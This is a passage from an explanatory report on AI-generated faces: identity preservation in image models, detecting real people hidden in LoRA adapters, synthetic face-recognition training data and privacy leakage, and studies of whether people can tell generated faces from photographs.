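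*Beyond Facial Consistency* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several approaches on 100 full-body photographs, each paired with a prompt. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 had the highest face similarity, 0.85, up from 0.33 for OpenAI's previous model. Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 0.59, and an open model that takes reference images scored 0.49. A model that uses face embeddings reached 0.75 but followed the prompts less closely than any other system tested.

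Scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026) reports scores of only 0.64 for GPT-Image-2 and 0.50 for Nano Banana 2 when these models generated new scenes. It compared each output with the average embedding of several photographs, while the other study used one reference image. A model that closely copies the face in its reference photograph may score higher when its output is compared with that same photograph.

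Ren and colleagues also found that likeness declines with repeated editing. For GPT-Image-2, similarity fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 after four edits, because each edit started from the errors of the last. Similarity was also lower for small faces, at 0.56 for those under a tenth of the picture's height compared with about 0.71 for large faces. Low-rank adapters improved likeness for several open models but often reduced image quality, and they did particularly badly with several people in one picture.

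The company behind the study, Phota Labs, sells a service that stores a reusable profile of a person. Adding it raised GPT-Image-2's similarity score for new scenes from 0.64 to 0.78. People who knew the ten subjects also preferred the results across about 1,000 comparisons. The company tested its own product, so the size of the advantage needs independent confirmation.

How well a model preserves identity also depends on the kind of edit. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) compared five editors and found that most preserved identity best when changing hair and worst when changing pose, which requires inventing parts of the face that the photograph doesn't show. A high identity score can also mean that the model changed little. In *Localize, Don't Beautify* (2026), a study of cosmetic surgery previews, FLUX 3 had the highest identity similarity, 0.86,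 but mostly returned the picture unchanged when asked for a facelift-style edit.

| Method | Photographs of the person | Computation for each new person | Face similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 face swap | Hundreds or thousands, and as many of the target | Several days | No comparable score |
| DreamBooth | 3 to 5 | About 5 minutes | Not tested on human faces in the original study |
| Low-rank adapter | As few as 20 | About 15 minutes | Better than the base model in several cases, but variable |
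| Arc2Face | 1 | No training, about 2 seconds per image | 0.74 |
| Reference image | 1 or more | No training | 0.50 to 0.64 in Ren and colleagues, 0.33 to 0.85 for the models cited from Xiao and colleagues |

None of these figures shows whether a viewer who knows the person would accept the picture, which psychologists have tested separately with generated celebrities.

### From hundreds of photographs to one

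These methods have many ordinary uses. Film and television producers can keep a character's appearance consistent across scenes, and advertisers can place a human model in a new setting without another shoot. Individuals can order a studio-style portrait, restore a blurred family photograph or change the background of a wedding picture.

The same progress has made many more people vulnerable to misuse. When a face swap required hundreds of varied pictures, actors and politicians were the easiest subjects because there were hours of footage of them. A method that needs only one photograph works on anyone whose face appears in a profile picture, on an employer's website or in a school photograph. Removing most of a person's pictures from the internet offers little protection if one clear portrait remains. Newer methods also don't need to be trained on each person, so they avoid the days of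 computation and much of the skill that had discouraged casual users.

The change was already visible among adapters, which still need several pictures of the person. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable models designed to depict identifiable people, which had been downloaded about 15 million times since late 2022. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of the 2,000 models they analysed more closely, 96% depicted women, and many had descriptions indicating that they were meant for making sexual images.

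### Finding an undisclosed person in an adapter

Sites that host adapters rely largely on uploaders' descriptions, tags and sample pictures to find out what the files do. An uploader can hide a real person's identity by leaving it out. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that examines the adapter itself.

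The program works because a low-rank correction reacts strongly to only a few kinds of input. In the earlier example, with B = (1, 2, 0) and A = (2, 0, 1), the input (2, 0, 1) changes the layer's output by (5, 10, 0), while the input (1, 0, −2) doesn't change it. Similarly, an adapter trained on captions that contain a person's name tends to react to text resembling that name. The program combines words and word fragments into prompts and looks for those that align with the adapter's strongest input directions, without generating any pictures.

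It then generates pictures from a shortlist of prompts, both with and without the adapter, starting from the same random noise. It favours a prompt whose pictures with the adapter resemble one another and those from other shortlisted prompts, but differ from the base model's pictures. For an adapter of the actor Brad Pitt, the best prompt was mostly nonsense but contained both parts of his name.

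Qiu and colleagues scored each result by its distance from pictures of the hidden subject, with zero as a perfect match. For real people, the average was 0.078 on one family of base models, compared with 0.396 for the best rival method that also had no hints. A method that received example pictures of the subject scored 0.171. When the creators of the test adapters replaced the names in the training captions with meaningless strings, the distance rose to 0.224, still under the researchers' limit of 0.3 for a match. The researchers also trained adapters to evade the search, and 4.0% of those that could still produce their subject escaped detection.

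The distance reflects general visual resemblance rather than facial identity, so a human reviewer must still decide who is in the pictures. The tests covered only two older model families built on U-Nets, while most newer generators use transformers. The method also looks for one dominant subject. A failed search does not show that an adapter is harmless. Hosting sites cannot inspect adapters that people exchange privately, or prevent misuse of models that need only a reference photograph and no adapter.

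## Can synthetic faces replace photographs of real people without exposing them?

Face recognition networks learn from hundreds of thousands of labelled photographs, and for years researchers collected these from the web without asking the people in them. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, published in 2016, contained about 10 million pictures of 100,000 people, and its website disappeared in 2019. European data protection law and a biometric privacy law in Illinois restrict this practice. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 well-known training sets, 13 of which were once public. Ten of those 13 were no longer available from their original sources, though copies still circulate. Synthetic faces could replace these photographs if they train recognition systems well enough and don't reproduce the faces of real people.

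Synthetic faces have other uses in research. An anonymisation program can replace each face in a street scene with an invented one in the same pose, so researchers can still use the picture to study crowds or test a face detector. But the person's clothes and surroundings may still identify them. Psychologists can change one trait of a generated face, such as its age, while trying to hold the rest constant, which they can't do with photographs of volunteers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US standards institute NIST used synthetic data to test how well recognition systems worked on masked faces.

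### Building a synthetic training set

A recognition network needs many pictures of each of many people. Builders often aim for 500,000 pictures of 10,000 invented people, about the size of CASIA-WebFace, a real collection that researchers took from the film site IMDb. A typical procedure has four stages:

1. Choose the identities, for example by drawing face embeddings at random and discarding any that lie too close together.
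2. Use identity conditioning to generate perhaps 50 pictures of each person, with different poses, expressions, ages and lighting.
3. Remove failed pictures and those that no longer match the intended person.
4. Train the recognition network, using each invented person's number as the label.

The second stage is the hardest. If the identity signal is too strong, all 50 pictures look like the same portrait, and the network learns little about how a face changes in profile or over ten years. If the signal is too weak, the pictures show different people under the same label, and the network learns to confuse them. DCFace, a dataset made with diffusion models, addresses this by combining the identity from one picture with the pose, lighting and general style of another.

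One way to measure the balance is to compare the cosine similarities of same-person pairs with those of different-person pairs:

separation = (mean for same person − mean for different people)² / (sum of the two variances)

In the HyperFace dataset, same-person pairs had an average similarity of 0.643 with a standard deviation of 0.125, and different-person pairs averaged 0.023 with a standard deviation of 0.074. The separation is therefore 0.62² / (0.125² + 0.074²) = 18.2. GANDiffFace, which fine-tunes a diffusion model on StyleGAN portraits of each invented person, had a separation of only 0.4, because many pictures with the same label looked like different people.

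A higher separation score does not always make a dataset better for training. The Vec2Face dataset had a separation of 9.4, about half that of HyperFace. Yet networks trained on Vec2Face judged 92.0% of test pairs correctly, compared with 89.5% for HyperFace, probably because its pictures of each person varied more. However, *SteerFace* (2026) reports that identity-conditioned generators can give a whole dataset a biased average appearance even when its pictures vary widely.

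### The remaining accuracy gap

In *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (December 2025), Vidal, Biesseck and colleagues compared 14 synthetic training sets with two real ones on eight test sets of real photographs. They trained the same type of network on 10 of the synthetic sets and both real ones. For the other four, which were not public, they copied results from the original papers, whose training methods may have differed.

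In five of the tests, a network must decide whether two photographs show the same person, and guessing would score 50%. Two stricter tests, IJB-B and IJB-C, measure how many true matches a network accepts when it may wrongly accept only one in 10,000 pairs of different people. The eighth test uses very small, low-resolution faces. The table shows some of the results.

| Training set | How it was made | Average of five pair tests | True matches accepted on IJB-C |
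|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace4M | Real photographs | 97.28% | 96.67% |
| Arc2Face | Diffusion | 95.99% | 92.66% |
| VariFace | Diffusion | 94.91% (copied) | Not reported |
| CASIA-WebFace | Real photographs | 94.74% | 86.66% |
| DCFace | Diffusion | 92.89% | 83.56% |
| Vec2Face | Autoencoder trained with a discriminator | 92.72% | 56.16% |
| DigiFace | Rendered 3D heads | 79.40% | 41.17% |
| SynFace | GAN | 66.75% | 0.18% |

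The best synthetic set came within 1.3 percentage points of WebFace4M on the pair tests, but on IJB-C the network trained on it missed 7.3% of true matches, against 3.3% for WebFace4M. Synthetic sets with similar scores on the easier pair tests can also differ widely on IJB-C, where DCFace and Vec2Face were 27 points apart despite being almost level on the pair tests. The stricter test is closer to what an airport or a bank needs, where very few impostors can be let through.

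Arc2Face's success does little to solve the consent problem, because its generator learned from millions of scraped photographs. *Beyond Real Faces* reports scores of 94.11% for VariFace and 94.70% for CASIA-WebFace when each had about 500,000 pictures, and no other synthetic set scored higher than VariFace. VariFace needed 6 million pictures to pass CASIA-WebFace, reaching 95.67%. Larger real collections still did better. On three of the pair tests, a network trained on 17 million real photographs averaged 99.14%, compared with 97.22% for the large version of VariFace.

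Researchers in 2026 still disagreed about whether synthetic faces had caught up with real ones as training data. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) says that networks trained on recent synthetic sets match, and sometimes outperform, those trained on real data. *Adaptive Adversarial Augmentation for Controllable Face Synthesis* (2026) reports that networks trained on synthetic data consistently fall short unless feedback from existing recognition networks guides the generator. Part of the disagreement may come from which real dataset is used for comparison, since CASIA-WebFace is much easier to beat than a collection many times its size. Real photographs also remain necessary for testing. Borsukiewicz and colleagues examined three synthetic test sets and were not convinced that any should replace the established ones.

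### Early evidence of memorisation

A generated face is only anonymous if it does not belong to someone in the training photographs. Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021), in *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces*, tested this by trying to identify the people in a GAN's training photographs. They trained StyleGAN on photographs of a known group, and used other photographs to train a classifier to recognise 8,631 people, including that group. They then generated about 17,000 faces, roughly twice the number of people the classifier could recognise, and used the classifier to find the closest match for each. They suspected that anyone matched more than about 20 times was in StyleGAN's training photographs.

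When StyleGAN was trained on photographs of 111 people, this method flagged 59 people as suspected members of the training set, and 41 of them were. Random guessing would have been right about 1% of the time. With 880 people in the training set, only 3 of the 21 people flagged had been in it, little better than chance. But people who appeared unusually often were still exposed in a large training set. In another experiment, 80 people had 300 photographs each and 2,000 others had 20 each. The method flagged 32 people, 18 of whom were among the 80. Training for longer also made the GAN easier to attack, even after its FID had stopped improving.

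Diffusion models can reproduce photographs they were trained on. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, took captions from the 350,000 most duplicated images in the training data of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, and generated 500 pictures from each. Different random noise normally gives different pictures, so when at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers suspected that the model had memorised an image. The 175 million pictures included over a hundred near-copies of training images, and 58% of the copied images were photographs of a recognisable person.

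That rate is low, and the search concentrated on the most likely cases. Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, so removing duplicates should help. It would not prevent all copying, because Google's Imagen also reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual images tested, and each of those 3 occurred only once in the training data. In experiments on small pictures, diffusion models leaked more than twice as much training data as GANs, and better models were easier to attack. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) reports 10 images that Midjourney v6 appears to have memorised. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes extracting training pictures from fine-tuned models that people had shared online.

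Nasr and colleagues counted only near-copies of a photograph. They did not count a new, recognisable portrait of Barack Obama, although they noted that such portraits can also harm privacy. In a synthetic dataset, new likenesses matter just as much as near-copies, because a supposedly invented person may have a real person's face in a pose that was never photographed.

### When resemblance is a leak

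Researchers usually looked for leaked identities by comparing every synthetic face with its closest real photograph and counting the pairs whose similarity exceeded a recognition threshold. Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues showed in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (October 2026) that this method is unreliable. When they compared HyperFace's synthetic pictures with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 0.3%, 57.4% or 97.4% of the pictures appeared to leak, depending on which of three recognition networks they used. SynFace's generator was trained only on FFHQ, yet all of its pictures appeared to leak from a different dataset, CASIA-WebFace. They call this "phantom leakage".

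The size of the collections explains much of the effect. The threshold allowed one false match per 1,000 pairs of different people. CASIA-WebFace has about 494,000 photographs, so if each comparison carried that risk, an entirely new face would match about 494 of them by chance. Real people also have lookalikes. In one comparison, photographs in CASIA-WebFace were more similar to the closest photograph of a different person in the collection than to the closest synthetic face, though both kinds of pair were above the threshold.

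*Not All Similarity Is Leakage* therefore uses the resemblance between real strangers as the standard. For each synthetic picture, the method finds the similarity to its closest real photograph. For each real photograph, it finds the similarity to the closest photograph of somebody else. Averaging over five recognition networks reduces the effect of any one network's errors. The result is a score called Scaled Overlap:

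SO = 100 × ∫ f_S(x) · F_R(x) dx

Here f_S is the distribution of the synthetic pictures' scores, and F_R(x) is the share of real photographs that score below x. SO is therefore the chance, as a percentage, that a randomly chosen synthetic picture scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Suppose four real photographs score 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, and two synthetic pictures score 0.42 and 0.52. The first synthetic picture scores higher than one real photograph and the second scores higher than three. That is four of the eight possible pairs, so SO = 100 × 4/8 = 50. A score above 50 means that the synthetic faces tend to be closer to real people than real strangers are to one another.

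This score detects copied pictures. The researchers also average the embeddings of all pictures of each person and repeat the calculation to detect copied identities.

A real identity can enter a synthetic dataset in two ways. In training-data leakage, the generator reproduces people from its training photographs. In identity-space leakage, the real identity enters through the input that specifies which face to generate, such as a real person's embedding. Earlier studies mostly examined training-data leakage.

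| Synthetic set | Real set | Role of the real set | SO for pictures | SO for identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | Source of the identity signal | 53.7 | 93.3 |
| CemiFace | CASIA-WebFace | Training data | 19.3 | 44.4 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | Both | 29.7 | 68.5 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | Both | 26.1 | 57.1 |
| SynFace | CASIA-WebFace | Neither | 13.0 | 20.8 |

Of the nine synthetic sets tested, only CemiFace, SFace2 and IDNet scored above 50 for identities. CemiFace, made with a diffusion model, gives the clearest evidence for the second route because its identities were far closer to the people whose photographs supplied its identity signal than to those in its training photographs. For SFace2 and IDNet, the same real collection supplied both the identity signal and the training photographs, so their scores cannot distinguish between the two routes.

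Five of the 55 pictures of each CemiFace identity were copies of real photographs. Without them, the identity score was still about 89, while the picture score fell to about 49. Most of the remaining pictures were therefore new, but they often showed real people.

A low score does not guarantee anyone's privacy. When the researchers mixed real photographs into HyperFace, SO rose in proportion to the share of real photographs, so a small number of copies barely changes it. If 10,000 leaked photographs replaced 1% of a million-picture dataset with a score of 13, the score would rise to at most 0.99 × 13 + 0.01 × 100 = 13.9. The researchers also recommend comparing individual pictures, using several recognition networks, to find the worst cases. Their method requires access to the original photographs, which many developers of diffusion models do not disclose.

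A recognition network trained on synthetic faces can still carry traces of the real photographs used to train the face generator. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Have I Seen You?*, tested 11 such networks and identified the synthetic training set every time. They also picked out the generator's real training dataset from seven candidates in 54.5% of cases. This reveals a dataset rather than a person, but it could help an investigator check whether a product depends on a withdrawn dataset.

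### Consent and skew in the source photographs

Even a generator that never leaks a real person's face was trained on photographs of real people. *Beyond Real Faces* treats FFHQ as a more ethical source than scraped celebrity pictures because its licences are permissive, but the photographers granted these, not the people pictured. DigiFace has a stronger claim to consent because its makers built it from scans of 511 people who had agreed. However, its rendered faces look unnatural, and face recognition models trained on them have low accuracy. Another team used Arc2Face to make the DigiFace faces more realistic. This raised average accuracy from 83.45% to 88.13% in the figures that Borsukiewicz and colleagues collected, but it also made the result depend on scraped photographs.

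The biases that FFHQ inherited from Flickr also affect how well a generator can draw different groups, because it has fewer examples of rare ones. In *SCHIGAND*, Kadali, Jehan-Morrison and colleagues (2026) used an FFHQ-trained StyleGAN3 to generate people of different ages and ethnicities and found that it had trouble with the hair textures of some groups. They blamed biased training data, although the fault may lie partly with CLIP, the network that matched the faces to the written descriptions. StyleGAN's truncation trick can make rare features even rarer. Skewed training data may also be one reason why viewers are most easily fooled by generated White faces.

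Recognition systems can inherit the skew. CASIA-WebFace is 84.5% Caucasian, 11.3% African, 2.6% Asian and 1.6% Indian, in the categories that Vidal and colleagues cite. The next table shows how accurately networks trained on different datasets matched photographs from each group:

| Training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace4M (real) | 97.6% | 97.1% | 99.0% | 97.7% |
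| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 88.4% | 86.3% | 94.2% | 89.1% |
| VariFace (synthetic) | 93.6% | 91.8% | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Vec2Face (synthetic) | 84.2% | 85.4% | 90.3% | 87.5% |
| DCFace (synthetic) | 80.7% | 84.0% | 89.5% | 87.2% |

Every network did best on Caucasian faces. VariFace shows that a generator can reduce a bias in its training data. It learned from CASIA-WebFace but generates demographic groups in balanced numbers, and the gap between the best and worst groups fell from 7.9 percentage points with CASIA-WebFace to 4.1 with VariFace, though a larger number of training pictures may also have helped. The gap was only 1.9 points with WebFace4M, a set of real photographs. VariFace has not been released, and Vec2Face and CemiFace, the most accurate public synthetic sets in the 2025 review, were not designed to correct demographic bias.

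## Can people tell a generated face from a photograph?

Experiments have produced very different results. In some, viewers did worse than chance, while in one with 1,664 participants they were right 85% of the time. In most of these experiments, people see portraits one at a time, about half of them generated, and say whether each is real. Comparing the results requires separating how well viewers can see a difference from how readily they call a picture fake.

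### Sensitivity and bias

In such a test, a viewer who calls every portrait real gets half the answers right without looking at the screen. Psychologists therefore use signal detection theory, which starts from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of synthetic faces that the viewer calls synthetic, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of real faces that the viewer calls synthetic. Sensitivity is

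d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If H and F are equal, d′ is 0 and the viewer's answers say nothing about which faces are synthetic. With H = 0.84 and F = 0.16, d′ is 2. The viewer's leaning towards one answer, or response bias, is

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

which is positive for people who tend to answer "real".

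Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, showed 96 portraits to each of 110 people. Half were photographs from FFHQ. ChatGPT had made the others, each an invented person in the style of a particular photograph. The researchers estimated that the average viewer called 20% of the synthetic faces synthetic, but also 38% of the real ones. This gives

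d′ = z(0.20) − z(0.38) = −0.84 − (−0.31) = −0.53

and a bias of about 0.57. Kramer and colleagues calculated both measures for each person before averaging, and got −0.50 and 0.51.

People who saw no difference between generated and real faces would have a d′ of about 0. These viewers' negative d′ means that they responded to a difference between the two but drew the wrong conclusion from it. They were right 43% of the time, and would have been right 57% of the time if they had reversed every answer.

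### When generated faces look more real than photographs

The first well-known result was that people couldn't tell the difference. In 2022, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid showed 315 people 128 portraits each, a mixture of photographs and StyleGAN2 faces. Accuracy was 48.2%, according to the summary in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026). In a separate test, 223 people rated the synthetic faces 7.7% more trustworthy than the real ones.

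Results can differ between groups of faces even when the average is near 50%. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) split Nightingale and Farid's data by race, then ran a new experiment in which 124 White American adults judged White faces from the same collection.

| Faces | Synthetic faces judged human | Real faces judged human |
|---|---|---|
| Non-White, 2022 data | 50.5% | 51.3% |
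| White, 2022 data | 69.5% | 52.2% |
| White, new experiment | 65.9% | 51.1% |

Viewers judged synthetic White faces to be human more often than they did photographs of White people, which Miller and colleagues called AI hyperrealism. Sensitivity in the new experiment was −0.49. The effect did not appear for other racial groups, probably because about 69% of the photographs used to train StyleGAN2 showed White people.

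### Why an average face misleads

Miller and colleagues explain hyperrealism with face space. A generator learns common features better than rare ones, so its faces should cluster near the average face at the centre. (StyleGAN's truncation trick, when someone uses it, pulls them closer still.)

To test this, the researchers had 610 other people rate the same pictures for one of 14 qualities, such as symmetry or smoothness of skin. These raters did not know that some of the faces were synthetic. They rated the synthetic faces as more average, familiar and attractive than the real ones, and less memorable.

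A comparison of these differences with the cues viewers had used in the first experiment showed that proportion misled them most. Synthetic faces looked better proportioned, and viewers took good proportions as a sign of a real person. They made the same kind of mistake with familiarity and memorability. They used attractiveness, symmetry and consistent lighting correctly, but relied on them too little to make up for the errors. They hardly used averageness, which would have been a useful clue.

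A classifier given only the 14 average ratings for each picture correctly identified 94% of the 200 faces as real or generated. People could therefore see the information needed to tell the two apart, although no single viewer has the averaged opinions of hundreds of others. The classifier had also been trained on faces from the same generator.

Participants who made more errors on synthetic faces tended to be more confident in their judgments of them, with a correlation of 0.39. About half of the participants performed poorly and had little insight into which of their answers were wrong.

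### Super-recognisers

Super-recognisers are people who score far above average on tests of remembering and matching faces. In Dunn, White and colleagues' *Too good to be true*, 36 super-recognisers outperformed 89 motivated volunteers by 7% and a typical sample by 15%. They were right only 57% of the time, according to PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*. UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) reports that some of the volunteers beat some of the super-recognisers. Super-recognisers may do better partly because they rely less on how familiar or memorable a face seems, which can be misleading.

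Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested 664 people on faces from StyleGAN3 in a larger study, *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. Half of the participants saw one face at a time. The other half saw a real and a synthetic face side by side and had to pick the synthetic one, which removes any bias towards answering "real".

Some participants first had about five minutes of training. They looked at six synthetic faces with visible defects, such as a single tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and read what was wrong with each. They then judged ten faces, learning after each one whether they had been right, and looked at the defects again.

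| Group | Synthetic faces detected | d′ | Correct with two faces side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 54% |
| Paid online participants, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 42% |
| Volunteers with typical ability, untrained | 30% | −0.47 | 42% |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | 64% |
| Paid online participants, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 48% |

The rise from 31% to 51% overstates how much the paid participants improved. Training removed their bias towards answering "real", so they called more faces of both kinds synthetic, and the averages imply that the share of real faces they mislabelled rose from roughly 46% to 51%. Their ability to tell synthetic faces from real ones did improve, but only from below chance to chance. Trained super-recognisers could tell the difference, though they still missed more than a third of the synthetic faces.

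The training helped both groups by a similar amount. Gray and colleagues infer that super-recognisers had not already been relying on defects, because the training would then have helped them less. The researchers also acknowledge that such training depends on defects that better generators may no longer produce. The trained and untrained participants were different people, and nobody tested whether the benefit lasted.

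### Does it help to know the person?

People recognise familiar faces well, so they might notice when a generated picture of a celebrity looks wrong. Kramer and colleagues tested this in three further experiments, using photographs of 100 celebrities and new ChatGPT-generated pictures of the same people.

In the first of these, 115 people judged pictures one at a time and rated how well they had known each face beforehand. They were right 52% of the time, with a d′ of 0.10. The average viewer accepted 70% of the real photographs but detected only 32% of the synthetic ones. Viewers who knew a face better were more likely to accept a picture of it as real, but they were not much better at telling real from synthetic. From the lowest familiarity rating to the highest, accuracy rose from 59% to 79% on real photographs and fell from 34% to 29% on synthetic ones. A viewer who knows an actor well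 has seen them in many lights and at many ages, and may therefore accept a slightly wrong likeness.

Reference photographs helped more. When Kramer and colleagues placed the picture between two photographs labelled as real, the average viewer detected 56% of the synthetic pictures, and overall accuracy reached 58%. In the last experiment, they removed the labels and told a new group that either one of the three pictures was synthetic or none was. When one was, the average viewer picked it out an estimated 26% of the time, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing among the four possible answers. Searching for other pictures of a celebrity is therefore most useful if the viewer knows that those pictures are authentic.

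### An experiment in which most people succeeded

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, got a much more encouraging result from 1,664 people aged 20 to 69. Each judged 20 portraits online between August 2025 and January 2026: ten FFHQ photographs, five pictures from ChatGPT-4o and five from Google's Imagen 3. The average score was 85.2%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2 if errors are evenly divided between real and synthetic faces.

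Accuracy varied with the generator, the device and the viewer's age. People on phones recognised 88% of the Imagen portraits as generated, but 80% of those from ChatGPT. Overall accuracy was 3.65 percentage points higher on computers than on phones. On phones, accuracy fell by 0.61 points with each year of age, or about 24 points over 40 years. On computers, it fell by 0.23 points a year, although few older people in the sample used one.

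Among phone users in their sixties, women scored 16 points lower than men. Older participants reported less confidence about spotting AI pictures and had seen fewer of them, but these differences explained only part of the decline in scores with age. Age, confidence and experience with AI pictures are hard to separate in a sample like this.

### Why the results disagree

Results differ most between Kim and Kim's experiment and the first one by Kramer and colleagues. Both used photographs from FFHQ and counterparts made by ChatGPT, but viewers detected about 80% of the ChatGPT portraits in one and 20% in the other.

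A better generator is unlikely to explain the difference. Kramer and colleagues say that their version of ChatGPT passed its instructions to DALL·E, an OpenAI diffusion model, while Kim and Kim used the image generation built into GPT-4o. If either system was newer, it was the one that made the easier pictures to detect.

The studies differed more in how they treated the pictures. Kramer and colleagues adjusted each synthetic picture by hand to match the colour temperature, saturation, brightness, contrast and blur of its corresponding photograph. Otherwise, the synthetic pictures would have looked uniformly clean beside the varied snapshots. Kim and Kim covered one corner of every picture with a white patch but describe no such matching. Among their participants who used phones, those who said they had relied on texture scored 4.0 points higher than others, and those who noticed a painted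 look scored 2.4 points higher. Matching the blur and colour would weaken these clues.

Practice may also have contributed. Kim and Kim's participants began with four pictures and learned after each whether they had been right, while those in the other experiment received no feedback. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) showed 172 young adults four labelled faces of each kind before a test with pictures from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. These participants also did better than chance. People may need only a few examples to learn what a particular generator's pictures look like, even if they learn little about synthetic faces in general.

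The participants also differed. Kim and Kim's were unpaid and took a game-like test that gave them a score at the end and was shared on social media. This probably attracted people who were interested in AI pictures and thought they could spot them. Kramer and colleagues paid participants from a research panel. In Kim and Kim's phone group, people who saw AI pictures more often did somewhat better (a correlation of 0.25), so exposure may explain some of the gap, but probably not 60 percentage points.

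Hand-matching is the most plausible main cause because it directly affects the cues that successful viewers reported, but no experiment has varied it alone. Surface colour cannot be the only clue. Sulimani and colleagues converted every picture to greyscale and cropped it to an oval without hair or background, and 54 people still judged about 65% correctly. Differences between the sources may have helped them, since the real faces came from a research collection and the synthetic ones from a commercial website.

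The choice of pictures matters for StyleGAN faces as well. Nightingale and Farid excluded synthetic faces with obvious defects, and Miller and colleagues defend this on the grounds that people who use such pictures to deceive also discard the bad ones. Gray and colleagues suggest that their participants did worse than participants in earlier studies because StyleGAN3 makes more realistic faces than StyleGAN2. However, StyleGAN3 mainly improved moving images, so differences in how the studies selected faces could explain the result equally well.

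People also tend to do better when the pictures are more varied. *What you see is not what you get anymore* (Högemann, Betke and Thomas, 2025) cites a study in which 50,444 people correctly identified 76% of synthetic pictures and 74% of photographs. The pictures included full figures and group scenes, which contain more hands, limbs and background for a generator to get wrong than a single portrait does.

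These differences also help explain the conflicting results on confidence. In Kim and Kim's phone group, confident people were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41, whereas Miller and colleagues found that confident people made more errors on synthetic faces. Confidence is a useful guide when a person's experience matches the pictures they are judging. In ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, the psychologist Amy Dawel warns that people who have played with ChatGPT or DALL·E may overestimate their ability to spot the most realistic faces. The hand-matched portraits suggest that people can also be wrong about pictures from ChatGPT itself.

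### Training people to use overall impressions

Participants in Nightingale and Farid's second experiment received a lesson on visible defects and feedback on their answers, and their accuracy was 59%. More recent training focuses instead on the qualities that made faces seem hyperreal. If viewers already notice these qualities but misinterpret them, they should be able to improve without learning to find defects such as a malformed earring.

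In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) directed people's attention to six qualities of faces without explicitly telling them how to use those qualities. The six were distinctiveness, memorability, proportion, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness, according to ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*. All 45 participants improved on faces they had not seen in training, and average accuracy nearly doubled. The best participants were almost perfect. People's confidence matched their accuracy only after training. A control study in which people took the test twice ruled out practice as the explanation, and an online version of the training also worked.

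A score can nearly double only if it starts at about 50% or lower, so part of the gain may have come from undoing hyperrealism. But viewers in Miller and colleagues' experiment were right about 43% of the time, so reversing all their answers would have raised their score only to 57%. Nearly doubling a similar starting score would give more than 80%, which requires people to combine the cues better as well as interpret them correctly.

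All the faces came from the StyleGAN series. In University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, Dawel says the team still has to find out whether the training works for other generators and how to make its benefits last. Faces from any generator that favours common features could also look average, and Sulimani and colleagues' participants did rate faces from a commercial generator as more attractive than real ones, at 4.58 against 3.55 on a seven-point scale. But users can now ask for a crooked nose, deep wrinkles or an unflattering expression, and the resulting face may not look average.

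DISCERN-AI, a programme from the University of Southampton, gives more direct instruction. It takes 15 to 20 minutes and has three parts, as University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes:

1. Correct the misleading cues. A well-proportioned or familiar-looking face is more likely to be synthetic, and a memorable one is more likely to be real.
2. Add neglected cues. A polished, high-quality picture is more likely to be synthetic, and a distinctive or quirky one is more likely to be real.
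3. Drop cues that don't help, such as smooth skin or a smile.

According to the University of Southampton's project description, the original plan was for participants to practise one feature at a time on a mixture of real and synthetic faces, guessing before they learned the answer. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments that tested the programme on 661 people using StyleGAN2 pictures. Training raised participants' accuracy from below chance to above it. They identified more of the synthetic faces and mistook fewer real faces for synthetic ones, so they had not merely become more suspicious. The training was still effective in a surprise test 20 days later, which is the best evidence so far that such a benefit can last.

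It has the same weakness as the other programme. The second lesson, that high picture quality suggests a synthetic face, may help with StyleGAN2 portraits mixed with Flickr snapshots, but it could mislead someone comparing a studio photograph with a generated picture that looks like a cheap phone photo. People who learn the rules for one generator may also become more confident in judging faces from the next one without becoming more accurate.

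### From half fake to mostly real

In a laboratory test, half of the portraits are usually synthetic. People looking through profile pictures meet a different and usually unknown proportion, which changes what their suspicion is worth. The rule is

odds that a suspected face is synthetic = odds before looking × H/F

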